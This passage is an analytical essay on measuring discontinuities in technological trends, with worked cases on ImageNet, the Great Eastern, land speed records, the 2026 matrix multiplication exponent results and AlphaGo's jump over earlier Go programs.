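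Elo's main assumption is that odds multiply along a chain of players. If A's odds of beating B are 10 to 1, and B's odds of beating C are 10 to 1, then A's odds of beating C should be 100 to 1. People can test this by having A play C. There is no comparable test for ImageNet, because the programs all classify the same photographs and never play each other.

Elo also has no fixed ceiling, since a program that beats all its old opponents can play stronger ones. But the check shows only that ratings predict results, not that each extra 100 points takes the same effort or has the same practical value. Nothing in the formula makes ratings rise steadily over time, so an analyst still has to look at the earlier records to see whether the trend is straight.

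### AlexNet's reputation and the years that followed

A jump of three to six years seems modest for such a famous system. The AI Index (2019), a survey of progress in the field, credits AlexNet with reviving interest in convolutional networks and deep learning. The organisers' analysis on the ImageNet website found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from luck in a few of them. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point, and the vast majority of entries in the next contest used deep convolutional networks.

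Much of AlexNet's importance came from what other researchers later did with the method, and a calculation that stops in 2012 can't include that. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, counting only entries that used the supplied data. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reached 3.57% by combining several networks, the deepest of which had 152 layers.

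The table shows how far each winner was ahead of a continuation of the 2010 to 2011 trend. These are total leads, calculated from the winning errors, not the sizes of separate jumps.

| Year | Winning error | Years ahead on raw error | Years ahead on logarithm | Years ahead on reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.9 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 12.2 | 30.5 |
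| 2015 | 3.57% | 5.3 | 18.2 | 69.2 |

The lead grew every year on every scale, so AlexNet looks more like the start of a change of pace than a single jump. The change is clear on the logarithmic scale, since the error fell by 8.5% between the first two contests, then by 36%, 29%, 43% and 47% in the next four. The trend before AlexNet is still estimated from only one interval, so the exact leads are as uncertain as the exact size of the jump.

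The table also shows that the choice of scale matters more as the error gets smaller. In 2012, the largest lead was about twice the smallest. By 2015, it was thirteen times the smallest, although all three columns describe the same winning programs. An analyst using raw error would conclude that the new methods had moved the field forward about five years, while one using its reciprocal would conclude almost seventy.

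Comparisons with people avoid this problem because they only require knowing which error is lower, so they hold on any scale that keeps the results in order. AI Impacts had five untrained people try the ImageNet task, and AlexNet was the first winner to exceed their median accuracy of 81%. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two trained annotators, and the 2015 winner beat the better one's error of 5.1%. Image recognition went from below the typical untrained person to above a trained one in about four years, between the 2011 and 2015 contests.

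## Choosing the earlier trend

AlexNet had only two earlier results behind it, so AI Impacts had no choice of earlier trend. Most technologies have longer histories, so a researcher has to decide what kind of curve the records follow and how far back the trend window should reach. Because the formula divides by the earlier rate, either decision can change the measured size of a jump by a factor of ten or more.

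### AI Impacts' rules

Choosing a curve amounts to choosing a scale. AI Impacts uses linear or exponential trends unless neither fits acceptably, and does not usually search for a curve that fits better. Its researchers choose the start of the window by looking at the records, and they reconsider it with each new record. For example, if a metric was almost flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might use only the data from 1967 onwards to calculate the earlier rate for a 1992 record.

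When a trend speeds up, AI Impacts recognises the new, faster trend only at the third fast record, after two jumps in a row. Suppose a metric rises steadily from 0 to 100 units in fifty years and then gains 50 units in each of the next three years. The first gain equals 25 years of progress at the old rate of 2 units a year, and it took one year, so the jump is 24 years. The second gain is compared with the average rate from the beginning up to the first fast record, which is 150 units in 51 years, so the jump is 16 years. The third gain would be a jump of 12 years if measured from the same starting date, but under AI Impacts' rule it belongs to a new trend of 50 units a year, so its jump is zero.

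Waiting makes sense because a single fast record may be a one-off, but it means a lasting change of pace appears in the list as two jumps.

AI Impacts has no matching rule for trends that slow down. It notes only that after a few slow years, a steep stretch may look like noise in a flatter trend. The researcher decides whether to keep the steep stretch in the window. For matrix multiplication, the jump is either 13 years or nearly 1,000, depending on that decision.

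### The *Great Eastern* on two curves

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, using an old formula that estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. By this formula, the record for warships rose from 1,883 tons in 1701 to 3,759 tons in 1852. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons.

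AI Impacts calculates that the *Great Eastern* was a jump of 416 years on an exponential trend. A rough check using its table gives a similar answer. Warships took 151 years to double in size, and the *Great Eastern* was 2.6 doublings larger than the previous record, which is about 395 years of progress. Subtracting the six years since that record leaves a jump of about 390 years. AI Impacts also measured the jump by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, and got 407 years.

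But the warship records bend upwards more sharply than an exponential curve. AI Impacts found that they lie closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. One divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a fairly straight line and would reach zero in about 1869, which would require an infinitely large ship.

The size of a jump is the number of years by which a record arrives early. The hyperbola for tonnage predicts ships of any size by 1869, so a record set in 1858 can be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* is a jump of 11 years on that curve and 13 years on the hyperbola for displacement.

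The ship's jump was already almost as large as possible. The ship was 6.1 times as large as the record warship, so one divided by the cube of its tonnage was about 1/229 of the warship's value, leaving less than half a percent of the distance to zero. If the ship had been a thousand times larger, the jump would have been only about a month longer.

HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two iron-hulled, armour-plated warships, shows the same effect. It was a jump of 77 years on the exponential trend. When it entered the record in 1860, the hyperbola was only nine years from reaching infinity, so no warship of any size could have reached the ten-year threshold. All eleven of AI Impacts' discontinuities in warship tonnage disappear on the hyperbola. The disappearance of those from the 1700s is evidence that the hyperbola fits better, because a large enough ship could still have reached the threshold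 then. The *Warrior* and its successors would have fallen short however well the hyperbola fitted.

A good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who tries enough formulas will usually find one that passes close to the records. This supports AI Impacts' habit of not searching for one. AI Impacts could not explain why ship sizes should follow a hyperbola, and that trend had to break before 1869 anyway.

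Later events support neither figure. According to AI Impacts, no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899 or in gross tonnage until 1901. Nuño Sempere's separate investigation, *Discontinuous Progress*, put its lead in length at about forty years. The ship was a financial failure, which may have discouraged imitators. These dates show that both curves were poor forecasts, one far too slow and the other too fast. They can't determine the size of the jump, because a jump is measured against what people could have expected from earlier records.

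The exponential figure is the more useful of the two, because it at least distinguishes a very large ship from an enormous one. It still depends on the years used to calculate the earlier rate. Using only 1804 to 1852, when warships grew faster, reduces the jump from about 390 years to about 214.

### Land speed before and after the jet

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it fits several short lines to the records, but not when it fits one long line. The difference comes entirely from the periods the lines cover, since the trend is linear in both cases.

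John Cobb set a land speed record in September 1947 that stood until the jet cars of the 1960s (Lobner, *Farewell, Craig Breedlove! Thanks for the Inspiration and the Memories*). Between 1963 and 1965, Craig Breedlove and Art Arfons took turns breaking the record, and Breedlove was the first to set records above 400, 500 and 600 miles per hour. Just before the second jet car, the record was rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year.

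If the earlier trend is 1.8 miles per hour a year, a gain of 20 miles per hour equals about eleven years of progress. If a trend fitted over a longer period rises by 5 miles per hour a year, the same gain equals only four years. Fitting the trend to the slow period alone therefore makes fairly ordinary improvements count as discontinuities.

The first jet-powered record, in 1963, was not a discontinuity even on the short lines, because the record had hardly moved for sixteen years and the formula subtracts all of them. The jumps of 12 and 13 years came from the third and fourth jet-powered records. The later records of the duel were much faster but were not discontinuities. AI Impacts' third-record rule should produce this result, because the fast stretch had become the earlier trend by then.

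One reason to use the short windows is that wheel-driven cars set all the records before 1963, and their progress in the last of those years indicates how much more they could be expected to improve. But builders of record cars had changed their machines before, and a forecaster might reasonably have expected them to do so again, which favors the long window. Three of the four jumps are so close to the threshold that we can't tell from either argument whether they count as discontinuities.

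### The matrix multiplication exponent

The choice of window matters far more for a record that an AI system set in 2026 for the matrix multiplication exponent. This exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) grows as they get larger.

The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices calculates n² entries, each a sum of n products. The work grows as n³, so doubling n multiplies it by eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method can be used for each of the seven products, and again for the smaller products within them. Doubling n then multiplies the work by only seven, so the work grows as n to the power 2.807, the base-two logarithm of 7.

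The exponent is the lowest power of n that methods can approach for very large matrices. It is a fixed number, but for a long time nobody knew its value. It can't be less than 2, because any method has to produce n² entries. The record is the upper bound on the exponent, the smallest power known to be achievable. Researchers lowered this bound, and many hoped that it would eventually reach 2.

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main improvements. The bound fell from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.522 in 1981 and 2.3755 in 1990. Over the next 34 years it fell by only 0.004, to 2.3713, in a result released in 2024 and published in 2025. Doubling n multiplied the work by 5.19 under the 1990 bound and by 5.17 under the 2024 bound.

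OpenAI ended the slow period in two steps. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) dates a bound below 2.258 to 24 September 2026 and the first proof of 9/4, or 2.25, to an OpenAI preprint of 2 October. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies the number of operations by 4.76. An unreleased internal model produced the proofs as part of a large collection, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website. OpenAI proved the bound of 9/4 for complex numbers without constructing an algorithm. Explicit algorithms followed before the end of October, in Pass's paper and in Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

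The calculation starts from the 2024 bound of 2.371339. Reaching 2.25 was a gain of 0.121339, and two years had passed.

- **Window from 1990.** The bound fell by 0.004138 in 34 years, or 0.00012 a year. The gain equals 997 years of progress, so the jump is 995 years.
- **Window from 1969.** The bound fell by 0.436016 in 55 years, or 0.0079 a year. The gain equals 15.3 years of progress, so the jump is about 13 years.

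The bound would have reached 9/4 in 3021 at the rate since 1990, but in 2039 at the rate since 1969. The table gives the result for other starting dates in Zadeh's list.

| Window starts | Bound at the start | Fall per year until 2024 | Jump size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.0079 | 13 |
| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.0091 | 11 |
| 1981 | 2.5220 | 0.0035 | 33 |
| 1986 | 2.4790 | 0.0028 | 41 |
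| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.00012 | 995 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.00017 | 721 |
| 2014 | 2.3729 | 0.00015 | 794 |
| 2021 | 2.3729 | 0.00051 | 237 |

Moving the start of the window from 1986 to 1990 multiplies the jump by 24. In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an improvement of 0.104, about 25 times as much as researchers achieved in the next 34 years. OpenAI's result is a jump of a few decades at most if the window includes that improvement, and hundreds of years if the window starts just after it.

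The shape of the trend makes much less difference. If the bound itself falls exponentially, the jumps are 1,022 and 15 years instead of 995 and 13. Anyone who expected the exponent to be 2 would more naturally assume that the part of the bound above 2 falls exponentially, which gives jumps of 1,212 and 26 years.

The choice of last record also matters little. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177 with help from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. This record came about two years after the previous one and equaled a little over one year's progress at the rate since 1990, so it was roughly on trend. If we use it as the last record before OpenAI's, the jumps become 1,014 and 16 years.

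Most of the jump came from the September result. Measured from the August record, using the trend since 1990, that result, a bound of 2.258, was a jump of about 950 years. The improvement to 9/4 eight days later was a jump of about two years, because the September record had already raised the rate of earlier progress. Treating the two results as one event seems reasonable, since they came from the same collection and were so close together, but a researcher who applied AI Impacts' procedure to each record separately would report two very different numbers.

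### Which stretch of history was the trend?

Progress was slow in those decades because of the limits of the laser method, a technique for deriving matrix multiplication algorithms indirectly. Every improvement of the past forty years relied on it, according to Dupont and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the limit of the method, though later refinements improved on it slightly. An online summary of the problem, *Matrix Multiplication*, notes a proof that even broad generalisations of the method can't bring the exponent below about 2.308.

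This limit makes the figure of 995 years harder to interpret. At the rate since 1990, the laser method would have reached its limit after about 520 years and never got to 9/4. OpenAI's proof started instead from a way of packing several multiplications of polynomials into fewer. The figure therefore measures how unexpected the result would have been to someone extrapolating the recent records, rather than how long the old method would have needed. The window from 1990 is the right one for that purpose.

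The window from 1969 gives the field's average pace, including its large breakthroughs. Arnold Schönhage's 1981 bound lowered the record by 0.258, more than twice as much as OpenAI's two results together. Measured against the progress from 1969 to 1979, it was a jump of 92 years. Someone who believed in 2024 that another such idea would eventually come had good reason to use the longer history, although 34 years without one might have weakened that belief.

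On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). With an exponent of exactly 9/4, no further improvement is possible, so this metric can't jump again, AI Impacts' rule for recognising a faster trend will never get its third record, and no later record can show which forecast would have done better. Both straight lines were also wrong in the long run, since each would eventually have passed below 9/4.

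### Fixed windows, judgement and ranges

An analyst can prevent some abuse by fixing the window for the earlier trend before looking at the new record. If people can choose the window afterwards, a company could advertise its result as a thousand-year jump and a critic could reduce the same result to thirteen years, both with correct arithmetic.

The rule for choosing the earlier trend still needs a justification. In Zadeh's list, using the last eight records starts the window in 1990 and gives 995 years, while using the last ten starts it in 1982 and gives 39. There is no obvious reason to prefer ten to eight. A rule can also be cautious for one metric but not for another. Using every record gives one of the smallest figures for matrix multiplication, but it gives the largest for the Eiffel Tower, where the records go back to 10,000 BC.

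Judgement can take account of things a rule ignores, such as a change of method or a gap in the sources. But the researcher usually already knows about the possible jump, since AI Impacts picked most of its trends because someone suspected they contained one. A partial remedy is to show someone only the records from before the jump, then have them choose a window and write down why. This would remove the temptation to aim for a particular result, but careful people could still disagree. For matrix multiplication, one person might start the trend in 1986, because the laser method accounts for all the progress since then, and get a jump of 41 years. Another might start it in 1990, because the pace changed then, and get 995 years.

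It is better to report the range of jumps across all defensible windows, with the starting date of each window and the reason for choosing it. That reason should not depend on the new record, and the window should contain enough earlier records that one unusual year does not dominate the rate. For matrix multiplication, the windows would start in 1969 (when the improvements began), 1986 and 1990, giving jumps of 13, 41 and 995 years respectively. Averaging these jumps would be a mistake, because the average would not correspond to any actual period.

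Although the range is wide, OpenAI's result is a jump of more than ten years for every starting date in the table, so it was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. It counts as a large one only if the trend leaves out the breakthrough of 1990. For the land speed records, the range extends below ten years, so a researcher who calls them discontinuities has to state which window they used.

In a similar check on bridges, AI Impacts found eight discontinuities in the length of the longest spans and reported that five of them remained after slight changes to the trend. Reporting this check is more informative than giving eight exact figures, and the check takes little extra work once the records are in a spreadsheet.

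## Deciding which earlier systems count: AlphaGo

For matrix multiplication, everyone can use the same list of bounds and disagree only about where the trend begins. In other cases, people disagree about what belongs on the list. For example, the transatlantic flight of 1919 was a 351-year jump only when compared with ships.

### An aeroplane in a contest of ships

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) covers the fastest craft that could have carried a weapon across the ocean, whether or not they ever did. Until the first long-range missiles of 1957, weapons could cross no faster than passengers, so AI Impacts reports the same jump for passenger travel. Liners had reached about 26 knots by 1909, and the aircraft that crossed in 1919, a modified bomber, averaged 106 knots. AI Impacts counts this gain of 80 knots as a jump of 351 years, beyond the ten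 that had passed. On a linear trend, that means ships had been gaining only about 0.22 knots a year. Any aeroplane able to make the crossing would have been far ahead of such a slow trend. Even one that flew at 60 knots would have been a jump of more than 140 years.

The year 1919 does not stand out in the trend for aeroplanes alone. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) finds only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, made by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. The bomber was not especially fast. It flew about 92 miles per hour faster than the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, a gain of less than 6 mph a year over sixteen years. The airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2.

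The list correctly leaves out earlier aeroplanes, because a machine that can't cross the Atlantic has no crossing speed. But someone forecasting in 1918 would have been foolish to ignore them. Anyone who knew how fast aeroplanes flew could tell that the first one to cross would easily beat the liners, and the only real uncertainty was when that would happen.

The intercontinental missile of 1957 is an even clearer case. AI Impacts puts its speed at roughly 10,000 knots and the jump at around 500 years. For the jump to be under a hundred years, the missile would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, and at that speed it would come down within 300 kilometres. Any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean at that time would therefore have been a jump of more than a century, however gradually rockets had been improving.

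When a new kind of machine breaks a record, an analyst should therefore calculate two figures, one against the previous record holders and one against earlier machines of the new kind. For the 1919 flight, the first figure is 351 years and the second is less than ten.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Silver, Huang and colleagues built AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and it was the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap.

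*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a project list in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a "particularly important" possible discontinuity to check, measured in Elo and adjusted for hardware. The item no longer appears in the March 2021 version of AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018), and the group's completed studies of jumps in AI cover only chess and ImageNet. Its page on Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), estimates that programs took at least 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beating the best players, which they did in 2017. AI Impacts does not appear to have published a figure for the size of Go's jump.

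Go players already have a scale for strength. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start of the game.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The report predates AlphaGo, so Grace could not have chosen the trend to make AlphaGo's advance look large or small. The evidence for the trend varies in quality. For the 1980s it consists largely of informed guesses from a Go programmer and a wiki, because programs seldom played in human tournaments. For the 1990s it comes from the Ing Challenge, in which the year's best program played strong young players for prizes that grew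 as its handicap shrank. Programs improved there by a bit under a stone a year, but unevenly. The handicap at which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not fall at all in another three years. The best data are for Zen19, a leading program that played people on the online server KGS from 2009 and gained close to one dan a year.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses public games between people and leading programs. Each result gives a rough limit on the program's strength at that date, after allowing for the handicap. At the end of 1997, for example, the program Handtalk played three young Taiwanese players of about 6-dan strength, each of whom gave it an eleven-stone handicap. It won two of the games, which suggests that it was around 6 kyu. By 2015, the best commercial programs had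 reached 6 dan on KGS. That is eleven ranks in eighteen years, or about 0.6 a year, noticeably slower than Grace's estimate. Part of the difference may come from the scales, because a rank on KGS and a rank in Taiwan need not mean the same strength.

Progress seems to have been slower still just before AlphaGo. Paul Christiano has put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan. If that is right, the best programs improved by only one or two ranks in the next three years.

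### How much stronger AlphaGo was

The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick simulated games from the current position and favours the moves that lead to the most wins. AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network. A policy network picked out moves worth considering. It first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in their games on the KGS Go server. A value network estimated who was likely to win from a given position. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

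In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match and 3–2 in faster, informal games. It ran on many computers for the formal match, but Silver and colleagues also tested a version that ran on one. They rated both versions in a tournament with other programs, using Fan Hui's existing rating of 2,908 to fix the scale.

| Program | Processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
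| Zen 5 | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine, one GPU | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine, eight GPUs | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

CPUs are a computer's general-purpose processors, and GPUs are graphics chips that run neural networks much faster. The version with eight GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Such one-sided results make a rating hard to estimate, because a program that almost never loses could be 900 points ahead or 1,200. Silver and colleagues therefore had it play opponents that started with four handicap stones.

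These games also allow a check without Elo ratings. Under the tournament's rules, four handicap stones were worth three free moves. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it this handicap, about what a player one rank stronger would win in an even game. Adding that rank to the three free moves makes AlphaGo roughly four stones stronger than Crazy Stone, which is four years of progress at Grace's rate of one stone a year. The version of Crazy Stone was also from 2015, so no more than about a year had passed. AlphaGo on a single machine was therefore a jump of about three years.

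### Adjusting for hardware

The gap between the one-machine and distributed versions shows how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its hardware. In early 2016, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from a rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. He doubted that the gain over earlier programs would have been nearly as large on equal hardware.

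An analyst who removes the effect of hardware from AlphaGo's gain also has to remove it from the earlier trend. Grace estimated that faster computers accounted for around half of all progress in Go programs, so better software alone would have added about half a rank a year instead of one. The eight-GPU version of AlphaGo gained 961 Elo points over Crazy Stone, which is about 4.2 ranks at the 230 points per rank used by Silver and colleagues. At one rank a year, this is a jump of 3.2 years, after subtracting one year for the time since Crazy Stone. At half a rank a year, it is a jump of 7.4 years. Adjusting for hardware can therefore make the jump larger, though Brundage's argument might lead one to expect a smaller jump.

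The estimate of one half is rough. According to computer-go.info, more processing power hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because they had no good way to use it. Monte Carlo tree search then made it useful again.

It is also unclear what equal hardware would be. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. AlphaGo with eight GPUs had an obvious advantage, but AlphaGo with one GPU may have been at an unfair disadvantage. Its rating was 2,181 with one GPU, 2,738 with two, 2,850 with four and 2,890 with eight. A bottleneck probably caused the drop of more than 500 points from two GPUs to one, since a single GPU had to run both networks for a search designed for several.

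Another approach is to estimate how strong Crazy Stone would have been on a larger computer. Grace found that doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points to a Go program, and less at higher levels. Going from Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs to distributed AlphaGo's 1,202 takes 5.2 doublings, so Crazy Stone might have gained up to 520 points. It would still have been almost 690 points behind distributed AlphaGo. This estimate is generous about the gain from extra CPUs, but it leaves out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, which Crazy Stone was not built to use.

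None of these adjustments accounts for the hardware used for training. Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on 50 GPUs for about three weeks, improved it through self-play for another day and trained the value network for a week. The one-machine version used the resulting networks, so it needed less hardware only during play.

### Jump sizes for AlphaGo

The figures in the table are new calculations from Silver and colleagues' ratings, not published results. Each is the Elo gain over Crazy Stone divided by the earlier rate of progress, minus one year. The three rates are Grace's one rank a year, the eleven ranks in eighteen years since Handtalk, and 1.5 ranks in three years, the middle of the range implied by Christiano's estimate for 2012. The last three rows halve the earlier rate to exclude past progress that came from hardware.

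| AlphaGo version and adjustment | Gain (Elo) | Jump at the rate since the 1980s (years) | Jump at the rate since 1997 (years) | Jump at the rate since 2012 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, no adjustment | 1,211 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Eight GPUs, full earlier rate | 961 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| One GPU, full earlier rate | 252 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Distributed, Crazy Stone scaled up, half rate | 688 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 11.0 |
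| Eight GPUs, half rate | 961 | 7.4 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| One GPU, half rate | 252 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The figures range from almost zero to nearly sixteen years. The largest come from the eight-GPU version at half the earlier rate, and they are probably too high because they count the effect of the GPUs as better software. The smallest come from the one-GPU version at the full rate. They are probably too low because they exclude most of AlphaGo's hardware, while the trend still includes hardware progress.

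The last column is the least reliable. If programs gained one rank between 2012 and 2015, the distributed version was a jump of 14.8 years without adjustment, and if they gained two, it was a jump of 6.9. A difference of one rank in the estimate for old programs therefore decides whether AlphaGo counts as a discontinuity. Grace's rate deserves more weight because it covers three decades and agrees with several kinds of data. At that rate, the system that played Fan Hui was a jump of about four years, and the improvement in software was a jump of perhaps five to seven. Either would make AlphaGo a clear departure from the trend, but not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

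Converting ranks to Elo adds some uncertainty. Silver and colleagues equate a rank with 230 points, but in their ratings Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, is only 1,498 points above GnuGo, an older program at 5 kyu. The two are ten ranks apart, which makes a rank worth about 150 points. With that conversion, and assuming earlier progress of one rank a year, the distributed version's jump is 7.1 years instead of 4.3. However, the KGS ranks may not match the programs in the tournament, because Silver and colleagues used the highest rank that any version of each program had reached. The handicap games suggest that the smaller figures are closer to the truth.

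Results against people can't establish how far AlphaGo moved the record, because there is no agreed way to convert between professional and amateur ranks. The site computer-go.info assumes that a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, which would put Fan Hui, the professional 2 dan AlphaGo beat, at an amateur strength of about 6⅔ dan. Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, would then have been less than one rank below him. In Silver and colleagues' ratings, the gap between them is 979 points, or more than four ranks.

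### What people expected and what the trend implied

When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that it was "at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go" and attributed the observation to AlphaGo's developers. But the developers, Silver and colleagues, had written that people previously believed such a victory to be at least a decade away. That describes expectations, and their paper does not fit a trend to earlier programs.

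Silver and colleagues' statement that a win over a professional was thought to be at least a decade away is weak evidence even about expectations. They cite three publications for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Someone who thought in 2002 that such a win was at least ten years off was right, since AlphaGo won thirteen years later. Only the 2014 article, in *Wired*, is recent enough to show that people still expected a long wait shortly before the match. In it, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a win would take about another decade.

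Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that opinions had varied. When he asked the games researcher Michael Bowling at a conference in early 2015, Bowling predicted that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Another acquaintance told him that specialists in game AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. These recollections show that not everyone was surprised, but they are no more systematic than the pessimistic quotations, and Brundage published them after the result was known.

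Crazy Stone was 979 points below Fan Hui in 2015. At one rank a year, programs would have caught up with him in a little over four years, around the end of 2019. They would have needed seven years at the rate since 1997, and about eight and a half at the rate since 2012. Coulom's guess was somewhat later than even the slowest of these trends implies. Part of the shock in 2016 came from some experts having expected slower progress than a straight-line trend implied, and that part does not count as a jump in progress.

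In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman programs in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and Brundage counted the prediction as only one year off. This is the best evidence that AlphaGo was close to schedule. But Brundage also noted that progress slowed after the prediction, so the same method applied in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Yamashita was nearly right partly because AlphaGo made up for that slowdown.

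Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of comparison. When Christiano measured Go progress in stones in a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps. He suspected that someone had looked back for a scale that made AlphaGo seem predictable, when Elo was the obvious choice. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph dated from 2014. This answers the objection to the scale, since Grace's rate of a stone a year also predates AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's suspicion applies more to the choice of period, because different periods give slower or faster trends and an analyst can pick one after the event.

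Christiano's estimates moved towards Yudkowsky's during the debate. He regarded the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which beat Fan Hui, as not far off trend. He first put its 2017 successor around five years ahead of trend, then recalculated using Elo ratings. DeepMind rated the successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at 200 points a year. Only five years had passed, which put the successor eleven years ahead by this calculation. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because games between related programs tend to exaggerate rating differences, which left between seven and nine. His final best guess was about ten. Yudkowsky also ended up near a decade, but for the much weaker 2015 program.

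### A small field and a large team

Brundage thought that analysts should also adjust for effort. According to Grace's survey, individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups had written almost all earlier Go programs, and one or two people had written each of Crazy Stone and Zen. Silver and colleagues' paper has twenty authors. Brundage argued that a large team of specialists with Google's resources ought to outpace a few enthusiasts, so its success should impress us less than if DeepMind had applied an existing program to Go.

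No one can yet convert an adjustment for effort into years. Doubling the hardware adds roughly 100 Elo points, but there is no similar figure for doubling the number of researchers. If an analyst adjusted for everything that made AlphaGo good, including its people, data and ideas, no jump would be left to measure. Someone who wants to know how strong Go programs had become should therefore not adjust for effort, though effort does matter for judging whether a similar jump is likely elsewhere.

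Christiano used it in this second way. He said rapid progress in Go was possible because there had been "extremely little investment" in it before. On this view, jumps occur mainly where few people have been trying, and they become rarer as a field attracts money and competitors use up the easy gains. AlphaGo would be poor evidence for similar jumps in areas where large companies already spend heavily.

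The explanation fits Go well, but it is easier to give after the fact than in advance. Yudkowsky admitted that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend about to break upwards, and he doubted that anyone could reliably pick such cases. Many neglected problems stay neglected, so low investment alone would not have singled out Go. The specialists Brundage mentioned came closest to predicting the jump, since they named both the problem and the kind of company that might solve it.

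### Neural networks as the newcomer

As with the Atlantic crossing, Go had a new method that followed its own trend. Programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go in late 2014, according to computer-go.info. At first these networks were too weak to appear in any list of records. One that several of AlphaGo's developers published in 2015 chose its moves without searching ahead, and it won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. After improving through self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, also without search. If Pachi was equally strong in both tests, the gain was about 660 Elo points, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate. Even so, both networks were weaker than Crazy Stone when they played without search.

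Other teams were also improving quickly. By January 2016, Facebook's neural-network program had reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. At that pace, it would have matched the single-machine version of AlphaGo within about a year, so AlphaGo was a jump of at most a year relative to this program's trend. However, a few months of data from one program are weak evidence for any forecast. People who followed neural networks had more reason to expect AlphaGo than those who watched only the strongest programs.

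An experimental version of Zen with neural networks also briefly reached 7 dan that January, after AlphaGo's match but before DeepMind announced it. If we date AlphaGo by its announcement, this version of Zen becomes the previous record. At one rank a year, the jump stays the same size, because AlphaGo's gain shrinks by one rank but we no longer subtract a year for the time since the previous record.

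### Versions that only DeepMind saw

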